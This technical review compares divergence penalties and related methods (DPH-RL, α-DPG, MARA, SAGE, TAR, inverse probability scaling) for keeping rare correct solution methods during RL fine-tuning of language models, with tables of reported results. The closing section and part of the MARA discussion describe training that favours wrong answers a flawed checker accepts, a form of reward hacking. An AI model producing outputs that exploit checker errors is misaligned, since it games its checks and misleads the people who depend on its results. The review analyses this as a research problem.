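The generator −ln u gives DPO as ε goes to 0, and u ln u gives EXO. Unlike in f-DPO, the choice of f doesn't change the target, because the target still comes from a reverse KL penalty.

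Han and colleagues tested f-PO with several divergences on Pythia 2.8B, and an α-divergence with α = 0.1 did best. Here α = 0 is reverse KL to the target, which EXO uses, so the best setting was much closer to EXO than to DPO. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred f-PO's responses over the starting model's 80.5% of the time, compared with 73% for EXO and 58% for DPO.

The next experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, f-PO won 45.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, and DPO won 40.3%. These f-PO runs also used the margin from SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the length of a response and drops the reference model. SimPO alone scored 44.7%, so most of f-PO's gain over DPO probably doesn't come from the divergence.

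Without a reference in the loss, nothing makes the policy keep skills it had before. All the reported results measure the quality of answers, not their variety, so a version of f-PO that lost every rare method could still have had the best scores in these tables.

### α-divergence preference optimization

*APO* (Wang, 2025) applies the same idea to online training. For each problem, the policy generates a group of responses and a checker or reward model scores them, so APO doesn't need preference pairs. APO standardizes the scores as GRPO does and turns them into a target distribution over the group that gives higher-scoring responses more probability. It then fits the policy to this target with an α-divergence.

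When α is near 1, the fit is close to forward KL, and the policy moves quickly toward high-scoring responses that it gives too little probability. If one of eight responses is correct, the target gives it 75% of the probability. At the first update, α = 0.9 weights the correct response about 15 times as heavily as each wrong one, while α = 0.35 weights it about 3 times as heavily.

APO starts with α at 0.9 and lowers it toward 0.35 only while the policy is both confident and improving. If rewards stop rising, α goes back up. This schedule is meant to help the policy find good responses before concentrating on them.

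Wang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems of medium difficulty, using three versions of APO and two other methods, one of them a variant of GRPO. All five finished with an average reward of about 0.6 to 0.7, and Wang concludes that the choice of divergence had little effect on final performance in this setting. The comparison doesn't include pass@k or any measure of variety among solutions, where a difference would be more likely to show. The paper does report that values of α below about 0.3 consistently made entropy collapse without a clear gain in reward, which suggests that the direction of the fit can affect variety even when it doesn't affect reward.

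Even at α = 0.9, APO can only cover methods that appear in the group of responses the policy has just sampled. It also compares the policy with its previous version, so no term in the loss penalizes the policy for moving away from the initial model.

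## Do forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties keep rare solutions in online training?

RLVR with a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon term usually solves more problems than RLVR on reward alone when each problem gets many attempts, but the choice of divergence may not be the main reason. In one of the two main studies, GRPO with a strong KL penalty did almost as well. In the other, the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon runs also trained on stored correct answers, and the reverse KL run didn't. Neither study tracked a skill that appears in 1% or fewer of the reference model's samples.

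### Training toward a target with any divergence

In 2023, Go and colleagues introduced f-DPG, which trains a language model toward a chosen target distribution p and can use any f-divergence to measure how far the policy is from p. f-DPO instead changes the penalty toward the reference. In f-DPG, the policy π generates responses, and each receives a pseudo-reward of −f′(π/p), where f is the function that defines the divergence. Training makes responses with above-average pseudo-rewards more likely.

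Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, apply f-DPG to RLVR, with the filtered model as the target. Suppose the filtered model proves a theorem by induction 98% of the time and by a counting argument 2% of the time. Partway through training, the policy gives induction proofs 89.9% of the time, counting arguments 0.1% and wrong proofs 10%. With the generators scaled so that they agree on small changes, the pseudo-rewards are:

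| Divergence from the target | Wrong proof | Induction proof | Counting argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −∞ | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −1.4 | 0.09 | 4.7 |
| α = 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.09 | 6.9 |
| Forward KL | −1.0 | 0.09 | 19.0 |

Ordinary RLVR gives both correct proofs the same reward. Here the counting argument gets a higher reward than the other proof under every divergence, because the policy produces it far less often than the target does. Forward KL gives it the largest reward. If a group of samples contains both methods, this counters the policy's drift toward the one it already uses more often. Dymetman showed that exact reverse KL can't be used with this target.

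### α-DPG on formal proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues call their method α-DPG because it uses the α-divergences. They number α in the opposite direction, so the values here are 1 minus theirs. The pseudo-reward is

min[ (p/π)^α − 1, 10 ].

A wrong response always gets −1. When α is close to 0, (p/π)^α is close to 1 for every correct response, so all correct responses get about 0, however rare they are. Training at the reverse KL end of the scale is therefore almost the same as maximizing accuracy with no KL penalty.

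The method computes p for a correct response by dividing the response's probability under the reference model by that model's success rate on the problem. It estimates the success rate from the same four responses it uses for training. Estimating the rate in advance from 128 reference-model responses brought no clear benefit.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, so a model can't score by guessing a final answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 theorems and sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 new ones. The last column gives the entropy of the lemmas that the proofs used, which is higher when the proofs draw on a wider range of lemmas:

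| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α = 0.001 (near reverse KL) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| α = 0.1 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α = 0.75 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 1 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |

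Moving toward forward KL increases coverage but lowers accuracy on a single attempt. With 200 theorems, half a percentage point is one theorem, so α = 0.75 solved 15 more than GRPO without a penalty but only 4 more than the starting model. The most useful setting may be α = 0.1, which raised pass@1 by almost 12 points with a net loss of one theorem.

### Did forward KL do better than a strong KL penalty?

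GRPO with β = 0.1 solved 174 theorems and forward KL solved 176. Its pass@1 was about a point lower, and its proofs used slightly more varied lemmas. Kruszewski and colleagues also counted the theorems that the starting model solved but the trained model did not. There were only three for α = 0.75 and three for GRPO with β = 0.1.

They attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL, by which they mean the way the policy is fit to its target distribution. However, the GRPO run that lost the most coverage had no KL penalty toward the reference model, and adding a strong one prevented the loss. This is evidence in favor of the ordinary reverse KL penalty. But if the code computed the penalty with GRPO's usual k3 loss, the penalty acted more like forward KL. In that case, the run shows that a large β helps but is only weak evidence about which direction of KL works better.

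The study also tested only one large β. A value between 0 and 0.1 might have given the same balance as α = 0.1, or a worse one.

α-DPG probably didn't preserve rare methods by rewarding them directly. The run generated 512 proofs at each of 200 steps, or about 10 per theorem in total. A method used in 1% of proofs had about a 10% chance of appearing among those 10. More likely, training near the forward KL end changed the model less, since pass@1 rose by 6.5 points instead of 14.7. Stopping GRPO early, at the same pass@1, would be a good test of this explanation.

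For later work, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest a different test, in which training starts near forward KL and gradually moves toward reverse KL. If the final model kept more variety than one trained near reverse KL from the start, the training path would affect how much variety is lost. Otherwise, the loss of variety would more likely come from which policies the model can represent.

### How DPH-RL works

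*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) introduces DPH-RL, which adds to RLVR a penalty for diverging from the reference model, but only on problems that the reference model can already solve reliably.

Before training, the reference model answers every training prompt eight times. A prompt counts as mastered if at least six answers are correct for Llama models, or at least seven for Qwen models. The reference model then answers each mastered prompt once more. If that answer is correct, the method stores it. Otherwise, the method discards the prompt or moves it to the hard set. This extra answer matters because a prompt can reach the threshold by luck.

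During training, the model generates 16 new responses to each hard prompt and learns from their rewards with no KL penalty. On mastered prompts, the loss is a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon term computed on the stored answers, with no new responses or rewards. A typical step combines 2,048 new responses with 256 stored ones. The reference model doesn't have to run during training, which saves computation.

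With forward KL, the term for a stored answer is −log π plus a constant, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss on an answer the model gave earlier. It pushes up the answer's log-probability with the same force whether the answer has become rare or is already more likely than it was under the reference. If the store held many answers per prompt, the loss would be lowest when the model produced them in the reference's proportions. With one answer per prompt, the model can keep lowering the loss by memorizing that answer.

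The Jensen–Shannon term behaves differently. Writing u for π/π_ref, its push on a stored answer's log-probability is proportional to

−½·u·ln[2u/(1 + u)].

The Jensen–Shannon push is zero when an answer is at its reference probability and negative above that, which discourages memorization. It is strongest when the answer has fallen to about 30% of its reference probability, and at 1% it is only a sixth as strong. Jensen–Shannon therefore pushes up an answer that has lost nearly all its probability less than forward KL does, even when that answer is in the store.

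### What happened on SQL and mathematics?

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write queries in the database language SQL, using a benchmark called Bird. They then tested it on new Bird questions, on a second SQL benchmark called Spider and on six mathematics benchmarks. Greedy accuracy is the score when the model always picks the most probable next token. The mathematics column averages pass@k over the six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64:

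| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no KL penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.5 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
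| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the benchmark used for training, the direction of KL made almost no difference to pass@16, and every method in the table scored below the starting model. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon had a clear advantage on Spider and on mathematics, where they preserved nearly all of the model's earlier ability.

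Li and colleagues conclude that a reverse KL penalty harms performance outside the training domain even more than using no penalty. Their conclusion holds for mathematics but not for Spider. DAPO is the fairest baseline because the reverse KL run used its settings. Compared with DAPO, the penalty raised pass@16 by 2.8 points on Bird and 3.9 on Spider, but lowered the mathematics average by 4.2.

The mathematics average is also sensitive to a few problems, because it weights each benchmark equally and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The model trained with forward KL solved 14 of them and the model trained with reverse KL solved 7. Those seven additional problems account for nearly a third of the 12.5-point difference between the models' averages.

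Li and colleagues also measured retention, the share of problems solved by the starting model within eight attempts that the trained models still solved. Models trained with reverse KL or without a penalty kept about 85%. Reverse KL kept more than GRPO on Bird but not on Spider. As in other counts of lost problems, some of the apparent loss is sampling noise.

Training on mathematics instead of SQL gave a similar ranking of the methods. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics, average pass@k rose from 65.4% to 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon, 70.4% with forward KL, and 68.0% with reverse KL. For Llama, every method lowered the average from the starting model's 55.1%. Forward KL lowered it least, to 54.4%, and reverse KL lowered it most, to 49.6%.

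The differences were smaller in a 32-billion-parameter model that already specialized in SQL. Its pass@16 on Bird was 79.8% before training, 78.8% after GRPO, 80.8% with forward KL and 81.9% with Jensen–Shannon.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues built a model that answered SQL questions in five recognizable styles, trained it further, and drew 32 responses per question. After GRPO with reverse KL, most responses used a single style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture. Because the experiment looked at styles directly, it is better evidence about modes than pass@k. But the starting model used all five styles readily, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a style with a probability of 1%.

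### Divergence or rehearsal?

Besides the direction of the KL, the two runs differed in which responses and prompts they applied the penalty to. The reverse KL run applied it to newly generated responses on all prompts, including the hard ones. The forward KL run applied it only to stored correct answers to mastered prompts. Using stored answers or exempting the hard prompts could each have helped without the change in direction.

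It is doubtful that the two penalties even differed in direction. Li and colleagues say their reverse KL penalty follows the standard GRPO implementation, which puts the penalty in the loss. If it used the k3 estimator, it too acted more like forward KL, but on responses that the policy wrote. The experiment would then mainly compare measuring the divergence on the policy's responses with measuring it on the reference's.

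The runs with intermediate values of α suggest that rehearsing stored answers accounts for much of the gain over reverse KL. A divergence with α = 0.2 is fairly close to reverse KL, but the run that used it also used the stored answers, and its mathematics average was 57.9, compared with 48.5 for the reverse KL run. Forward KL scored only 3.1 points higher than α = 0.2. On Bird, all three intermediate values gave a lower pass@16 than either KL, which is hard to explain if the direction of the KL is what matters. A run with exact reverse KL on the same stored answers would separate the effect of rehearsal from that of direction, but the study doesn't include one.

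Li and colleagues also varied how much the model rehearsed, using Jensen–Shannon throughout:

| Correct answers needed out of 8 | Prompts with stored answers | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 692 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 87.2 |
| 7 | 1,529 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 87.2 |
| 6 | 2,248 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| 5 | 3,175 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| No threshold | 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

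Without a threshold, every prompt was used for both rehearsal and reward. This setting had the best pass@16 on both benchmarks and beat the starting model on Bird. Rehearsing on all prompts instead of a quarter of them raised pass@16 on Bird by 4.2 points, while switching from forward KL to Jensen–Shannon on the same prompts raised it by 0.8.

This setting's greedy accuracy was 57.4%, just below GRPO's 58.5%. Li and colleagues advise against it. When the reference model solves a prompt only once in eight attempts, the single correct answer is an unrepresentative sample, and the trained model can satisfy both parts of the loss by copying it. They recommend the strictest threshold, at which they stored all eight answers to each prompt. But for a user who can check many attempts, giving up one point of greedy accuracy to gain nine points of pass@16 over GRPO looks like a good trade.

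### A study where reverse KL did better

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics. Their method, FRPO, starts from the fact that an early token affects everything the model writes afterwards. If the first word of a proof commits the model to a counting argument, that choice also determines how much the later text will differ from the reference. GRPO's usual KL loss treats each token separately and misses this effect. FRPO instead gives each token the weight

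A − β·(sum of log[π/π_ref] over this token and all later ones),

where A is the GRPO score of the response. The order of the steps matters. When Yao and colleagues subtracted the KL from the reward before GRPO normalized the scores, training collapsed in all three models they tried.

One experiment compared forward and reverse KL penalties on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using k3 estimators for both. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, pass@16 was 52.4% with reverse KL and 47.8% with forward KL. GRPO without a penalty reached 49.5%, so forward KL was worse than no penalty in this experiment. Reverse KL led on five of the six benchmarks, and forward KL led on AIME 2025.

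Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. The estimator may also be part of the problem. They point out that k3 is never negative, so summing it can only penalize a token. If a token has become ten times rarer than under the reference, the exact forward KL gradient gives it a bonus of 9β for its own part of the penalty. Using the k3 value instead deducts 14β, which discourages the policy from recovering the token.

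The advantage of reverse KL also depended on an implementation detail. When Yao and colleagues subtracted a rough baseline from the k3 penalties, reverse KL averaged 47.9% and forward KL averaged 46.4%.

The main FRPO experiments allow a second, less direct comparison, because GRPO's usual KL loss acts more like forward KL if it uses the k3 estimator. On a 30-billion-parameter model, FRPO averaged 72.6% and the KL loss 61.8%. On a 4-billion-parameter model, FRPO averaged 66.6% and the KL loss 68.3%. FRPO changes both the direction of the penalty and how it assigns credit to tokens, so these results don't show how much each change matters. Sixteen attempts are also too few to show much about rare skills.

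### Forward KL in RLHF with learned rewards

In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose DAR, a method that uses reverse KL for the penalty and forward KL to fit the policy. DAR penalizes divergence from both the original model and the current policy. (They call these penalties forward KL, but the formulas are reverse KL.) Together, the two penalties act like a single penalty for diverging from a geometric average of the two models. DAR then fits the resulting target with forward KL, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the policy's latest responses, with more weight on the better ones.

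On summarization and dialogue tasks, judges preferred DAR's responses over the starting model's in 92.4% of comparisons on average, and GRPO's in 85.2%. When ordinary reinforcement learning replaced the forward KL fit, with the same two penalties, training was unstable and reward collapsed. So a forward KL fit can make training more reliable. But He and colleagues measured reward and win rates and did not measure the variety of responses.

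DAR's settings also give old skills little protection. In some of the main ablations, the original model has a weight of only 0.1 in the geometric average. If a counting argument has fallen from 1% to 0.01%, a response that uses it gets a weight of 100^0.1, or about 1.6, compared with 100 if the original model had full weight. Results improved steadily as the original model's weight fell, but at zero, responses became needlessly long and 8% of them never ended properly.

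He et al. argue that standard PPO is too restrictive because it keeps the policy π close to both the original model and π_t, the policy that generated the latest samples. PPO's clipping acts like a limit on KL(π_t || π). This is a forward KL, but it controls the size of each update and doesn't protect the original model's skills. The results also don't clearly show that clipping was the obstacle. When they added a KL penalty toward the current policy to PPO, the reward was 9.58 with clipping and 9.52 without it, compared with 9.07 for standard PPO.

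### More wrong answers and very large weights

A policy that covers every correct response may also give more wrong ones. Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with two correct responses and one wrong one. The filtered model gives each correct response half the time. One policy gives all three about equally often, so it is wrong 34% of the time. Another gives the correct responses 80% and 10% of the time and is wrong 10% of the time. Their divergences from the filtered model are:

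| Divergence | Even policy, 34% wrong | Uneven policy, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| α = 0.1 | 3.47 | 1.33 |

Forward KL favors the policy that is wrong more than three times as often. That could be the right choice for a theorem prover with a proof checker and 256 attempts, but it would be a poor one for a chatbot that gives one answer.

Minimizing forward KL on the policy's own samples also produces very large weights. The ratio p/π for a response is a product over its tokens. If every token in a correct proof is 1% less likely under the policy than under the target, the ratio reaches 11 after about 240 tokens and 23,000 after 1,000. A few such proofs could dominate an update. Kruszewski and colleagues found training unstable at α = 0.5 and above unless they capped the pseudo-reward at 10.

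The cap weakens the method's protection for the rarest responses. At α = 1, a response reaches the maximum weight of 10 when its probability falls to an eleventh of its target. If it then becomes a hundred times rarer, each sample still gets a weight of 10, but there are a hundred times fewer samples, so the average push on the response falls a hundredfold. Uncapped forward KL would raise the weight to compensate. With a lower α, the cap applies only at a larger ratio of target to current probability (121 for α = 0.5), but rare responses get smaller weights before they reach it.

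### Rare skills that never enter the store

Sampling from the reference avoids these large weights because every stored answer counts equally. If the stored answers include a solution method that the policy has stopped using, training can also reinforce it, which is impossible using only the policy's own samples.

DPH-RL is poorly suited to keeping rare solutions. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, the problem goes into the hard set, where no divergence term protects the solution. For a mastered problem, the usual version stores one answer, so a method used in 1% of correct answers has about a 1% chance of being stored. Storing eight answers raises that chance to about 8%, but a method used in 0.1% of correct answers would still be missing from all eight 99% of the time.

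A larger store would take much more compute to build. For a 95% chance of including a method that the reference model uses 0.1% of the time, the model would have to answer each prompt about 3,000 times. That is 27 million answers for the 8,958 Bird training prompts, compared with about 430,000 for the reinforcement learning itself.

A small store of reference answers can even discourage the policy from using methods missing from the store. If all eight stored proofs of a theorem use induction, forward KL toward those eight is lowest when the policy never uses a counting argument. Drawing fresh answers from the reference throughout training would remove this bias, but it would still often miss rare methods. At DPH-RL's rate of 256 answers per step, each mastered prompt would receive about 24 answers over the whole run. A method the reference uses 1% of the time would then have a 21% chance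 of appearing at least once, and a method it uses 0.1% of the time would have a 2% chance.

Methods that apply to many problems are more likely to survive than these figures suggest. If the reference used counting arguments in 1% of its answers to every mastered prompt, a store of 2,248 answers would contain about 22 examples. A network that learns from those examples might keep using the method on other problems too. A trick that solves only one problem has no examples from other problems, so its survival depends on whether the reference happened to use it in the stored answers.

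## Can rare skills be kept without changing the divergence?

Changing the reward, the reference policy or the preference data can make a rare correct method as common as an equally good one that started out more common, which no f-divergence penalty can do. Such changes have produced clear gains on some tasks with many valid answers. But most of them can only affect responses that the policy still produces, and by favoring rare answers they can also favor rare mistakes that are rewarded as correct.

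### How MARA makes good answers equally likely

Under a KL penalty, responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds, so changing those odds takes unequal rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues use this in Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch of responses, MARA sets a threshold for what counts as good and picks an anchor z, the good response with the highest probability under the reference. Every good response y then gets the reward

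r(z) + β·[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

Responses below the threshold keep their original reward.

Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and both earn a reward of 1. The common answer is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1. The rare answer gets a bonus of β·ln 99, which raises its reward to 1 + β·ln 99. The tilted distribution multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), so the bonus multiplies the rare answer's weight by 99. The two weights are then equal, and the best policy gives each answer half the time. This works at any β because the bonus is proportional to β.

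At β = 0.001 the bonus is only 0.0046, but GRPO's scoring can magnify it. If all 16 responses in a group are correct and only one gives the rare answer, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that small difference in reward into a score of nearly 4 for the rare answer.

The proof covers only reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues also report equal probabilities in a simulation with forward KL, but the exact forward KL optimum for the two answers above would give the rare one a probability of 79%.

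MARA also removes differences in reward among good responses, since they all start from the anchor's reward. If 60% of people prefer one method and 40% another, MARA doesn't penalize the less popular method as long as both clear the threshold, whereas changing the divergence would leave that penalty in place.

A weakness of MARA is that it equalizes the probabilities of individual responses, not methods, so a method that can be worded in ten times as many ways gets ten times the probability. If a checker tests only the final answer, rambling solutions that end in the right number pass, and they vastly outnumber clear ones, so the exact optimum would consist mostly of rambling. Real training stops well short of this optimum because the policy rarely produces such text.

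### What happened in the MARA experiments?

The simplest test was the earlier task of answering 1 or 2 for equal reward. Ordinary training of Qwen2.5-3B usually collapsed onto 1, the answer the starting model was already more likely to give. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often and still earned nearly full reward. Both answers were easy to find, so the test shows that MARA can prevent collapse but not whether it can save a skill that has a probability of only 1%.

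GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward. They added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, and drew ten responses to each of a set of creative test questions:

| Training | Reward from a separate model | Distinct answers | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
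| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard error on the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, so the gain with reverse KL could be noise, while the gain with forward KL is more convincing. Measured by embeddings, both versions of MARA produced less variety than the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality, which oversimplifies the results in this table.

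The results on molecules are also mixed, since MARA found somewhat more good molecules but they weren't more varied in structure. Each task was to design molecules that should bind to a protein and that chemists could make, with 10,000 evaluations of the reward. Compared with REINVENT, a standard algorithm for this work, MARA raised the number of unique molecules scoring above 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. A measure of the number of structurally distinct groups went from 67 to 59 on the first task and from 35 to 36 on the second.

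### Dividing the reward by frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the estimated probability of its outcome. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains 12 induction proofs, one counting argument and three wrong proofs. Induction proofs make up 75% of the group, so each gets 1/0.75, or 1.33, while the counting argument gets 16. GRPO then subtracts the group's average of 2, which leaves the counting argument with a large positive score and the induction proofs with slightly negative ones.

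This training makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so the two methods move toward equal shares. Rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 lead to shares of 53% and 47%. A small difference in reward therefore has a small effect, unlike in the tilted distribution at low β.

The method requires knowing which outcome each response belongs to. On a mathematics problem where the outcome is the final answer, all correct solutions share one outcome, so the method gives a counting argument no advantage over induction. The paper reports that the policy still converges on a few approaches within each outcome. Protecting a rare approach would require a way to recognize it.

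The main test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid solutions that a program can list, such as all the causal graphs consistent with some data. The table shows the share of valid solutions that each trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D reconstruction | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

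These are much larger gains than any change of divergence has produced in the studies so far. But without figures for the model before training, it's unclear whether the method preserved old solutions or taught new ones. On causal graphs, the result also ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and on a cap on the weight of rare outcomes. The 44% comes from the best of the 15 settings.

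The same paper reports large gains on the molecule tasks, but against a weak baseline. On the first task, REINVENT found 418 molecules scoring above 0.85, and inverse probability scaling found 1,580. In GX-Chen and colleagues' tests, REINVENT alone found 1,614 with the same threshold and number of evaluations. The two setups may differ in other ways, but this discrepancy makes the gain hard to interpret.

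### Reshaping the reference

SAGE, a method from Lee and colleagues, leaves the reward unchanged and penalizes divergence from q·π_ref, where q is a positive weight for each response. The optimal policy is then proportional to q·π_ref·exp(r/β), so doubling q for one response doubles its odds against the others. When good responses have equal rewards, MARA is equivalent to choosing q so that it cancels the differences in their reference probabilities. SAGE computes q from signs that the model is at a point where its reasoning could branch, without using the reward.

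The most successful version sets each token's weight using the entropy H of the next-token distribution. The weight is 1 + 0.3·(H − 1.2) when H is above 1.2, and 1 otherwise. A response's q is the product of its tokens' weights.

At a given point in a text, this formula gives every possible next token the same weight, because the entropy doesn't depend on which token the model picks. SAGE therefore favors neither method at the word that decides between induction and counting. Counting gains only if the model is more uncertain in the text that follows it than in the text that follows induction. Lee and colleagues overlook this in a worked example, where the first token has an entropy of 5.0 on a rare route and 0.1 on a common one. Both routes start from the same prompt, so the two values should be equal.

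SAGE may help for a different reason. Lee and colleagues estimate the penalty with k3. If their code puts this estimate in the loss, as GRPO usually does, the average gradient at each point is q times that of forward KL. SAGE would then be a forward KL penalty that gets stronger where the model is uncertain, which is often where solution methods begin to differ.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and averaged the results over three benchmarks:

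| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO, forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with SAGE | 28.4% | 72.9% |

SAGE and forward KL score almost the same at 256 attempts. SAGE leads by about two points at one attempt, but pass@1 on individual benchmarks varied by three to six points between seeds.

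Lee and colleagues also made one of the few measurements of a skill near 1%. Among correct solutions to AIME problems, proof by contradiction appeared in 0.7% before training, 0.8% after GRPO and 3.3% after SAGE. The skill seems to have become more common after SAGE, and GRPO didn't reduce it, but the percentages probably come from only a handful of proofs, identified by keyword search. With pass@1 between 3% and 6% on these problems, 16 attempts at each of 60 problems yield only about 30 to 60 correct solutions per run.

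### Choosing rare answers as the preferred ones

DPO can favor rare answers through its training pairs. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample a pool of responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. They use the most unusual high-scoring response as the preferred one and the most ordinary low-scoring response as the rejected one. A response can count as unusual if, for example, the model gives it a low probability or it uses infrequent words. They keep the usual DPO loss, with its reverse KL penalty.

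Choosing from a large pool of responses makes far better use of rare ones than sampling pairs at random. A method with a 1% probability seldom appears in a random pair but will probably appear in a pool of 100, the size used in one of the experiments. If it also scores well, its rarity makes it likely to be chosen.

In one task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before further training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time, and on average across the three attributes, 24% of its valid answers were unique. Online DPO lowered that average to 9%, while the online version of Diverse Preference Optimization raised it to 54% with about the same quality score. In another task, which was to list five words for a story with a given title, one setting of the method produced 75% more unique words than DPO, with quality 6%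 lower.

Training on fixed preference pairs has no built-in stopping point, though. If the dataset always ranks a rare answer above a common one, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, even after the rare answer has become the more common one. Online training can correct this because it remeasures rarity on new responses.

### Preserving or equalizing?

A KL penalty toward the reference is meant to preserve proportions, so a correct method used 1% of the time should stay at about 1%. MARA and inverse probability scaling are meant to equalize proportions, so the same method should become as common as its alternatives. A model can meet one of these goals without meeting the other.

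Equalizing is attractive when someone wants many different candidates, as in drug design, or when a checker can pick the best of a few attempts. It can make results worse when the model gives only one answer. In the earlier example, induction proofs were right 95% of the time and counting arguments 80% of the time. Using counting arguments for 1% of proofs gives 94.9% accuracy, and using them for half gives 87.5%. Likewise, few people would want half of all condolence letters written in slightly old-fashioned prose.

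MARA can also be adjusted to raise rare answers only partway. Halving its bonus would raise the probability of the answer that starts at 1% to about 9%. Unlike the entropy weight in H-DPO, the halved bonus would raise only high-reward responses.

Favoring unlikely answers can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. One method they compared lowers the reward of a correct response if it is among the likelier ones in its group. With this method, the two models' average pass@1 was 16.4% and 23.8%, lower than before training and well below the 24.8% and 37.9% reached with GRPO. They didn't test MARA or inverse probability scaling, whose bonuses work differently.

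### Methods that have stopped appearing

MARA, inverse probability scaling and SAGE all adjust what the policy learns from its own responses, so they miss any skill that doesn't appear in those responses, as does a divergence computed on them. At best, they keep a skill from becoming too rare to appear.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie simulated how hard it is for rare correct responses to recover under ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty. Their toy policy had 300 possible responses, including two groups of correct ones with equal rewards. In 92% of 900 runs, one of the correct groups became so rare that batches averaged less than one example of it. The group rose back above that level within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs.

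Their remedy, TAR, rehearses stored answers from the reference model, as DPH-RL does, but chooses and uses them differently. The reference model answers each training problem 128 times, and TAR keeps up to three correct answers that differ most in meaning. A correct method used in 1% of responses has a 72% chance of appearing at least once among the 128, and selecting for different meanings makes it more likely to be kept. A method used in 0.1% of responses has only a 12% chance of appearing.

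During training, TAR reinforces a stored answer only if it has become less likely than it was under the reference model. It therefore preserves a rare method without pushing it above its original probability. After training, at most 4% of the correct reference solutions tested, including solutions to problems outside the training set, had become ten or more times less likely. Pass@8 was slightly higher than with GRPO, averaging 46.9% and 61.1% for the two models, compared with 45.4% and 60.2%.

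Diverse Preference Optimization can also reach methods that the policy has dropped, but only in its offline form, which draws the pool from the model before training.

### Rare mistakes that the reward accepts

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the reward objective does not distinguish correct responses from wrong ones that the checker accepts. Suppose the reference gives an induction proof 98% of the time, a counting argument 1% and an invalid proof that the checker accepts 1%. Under a KL penalty in either direction, all three keep those shares. Under MARA, the best policy gives each a probability of one third, so a third of its proofs are invalid. Inverse probability scaling has the same effect if it counts the invalid proof as a separate outcome.

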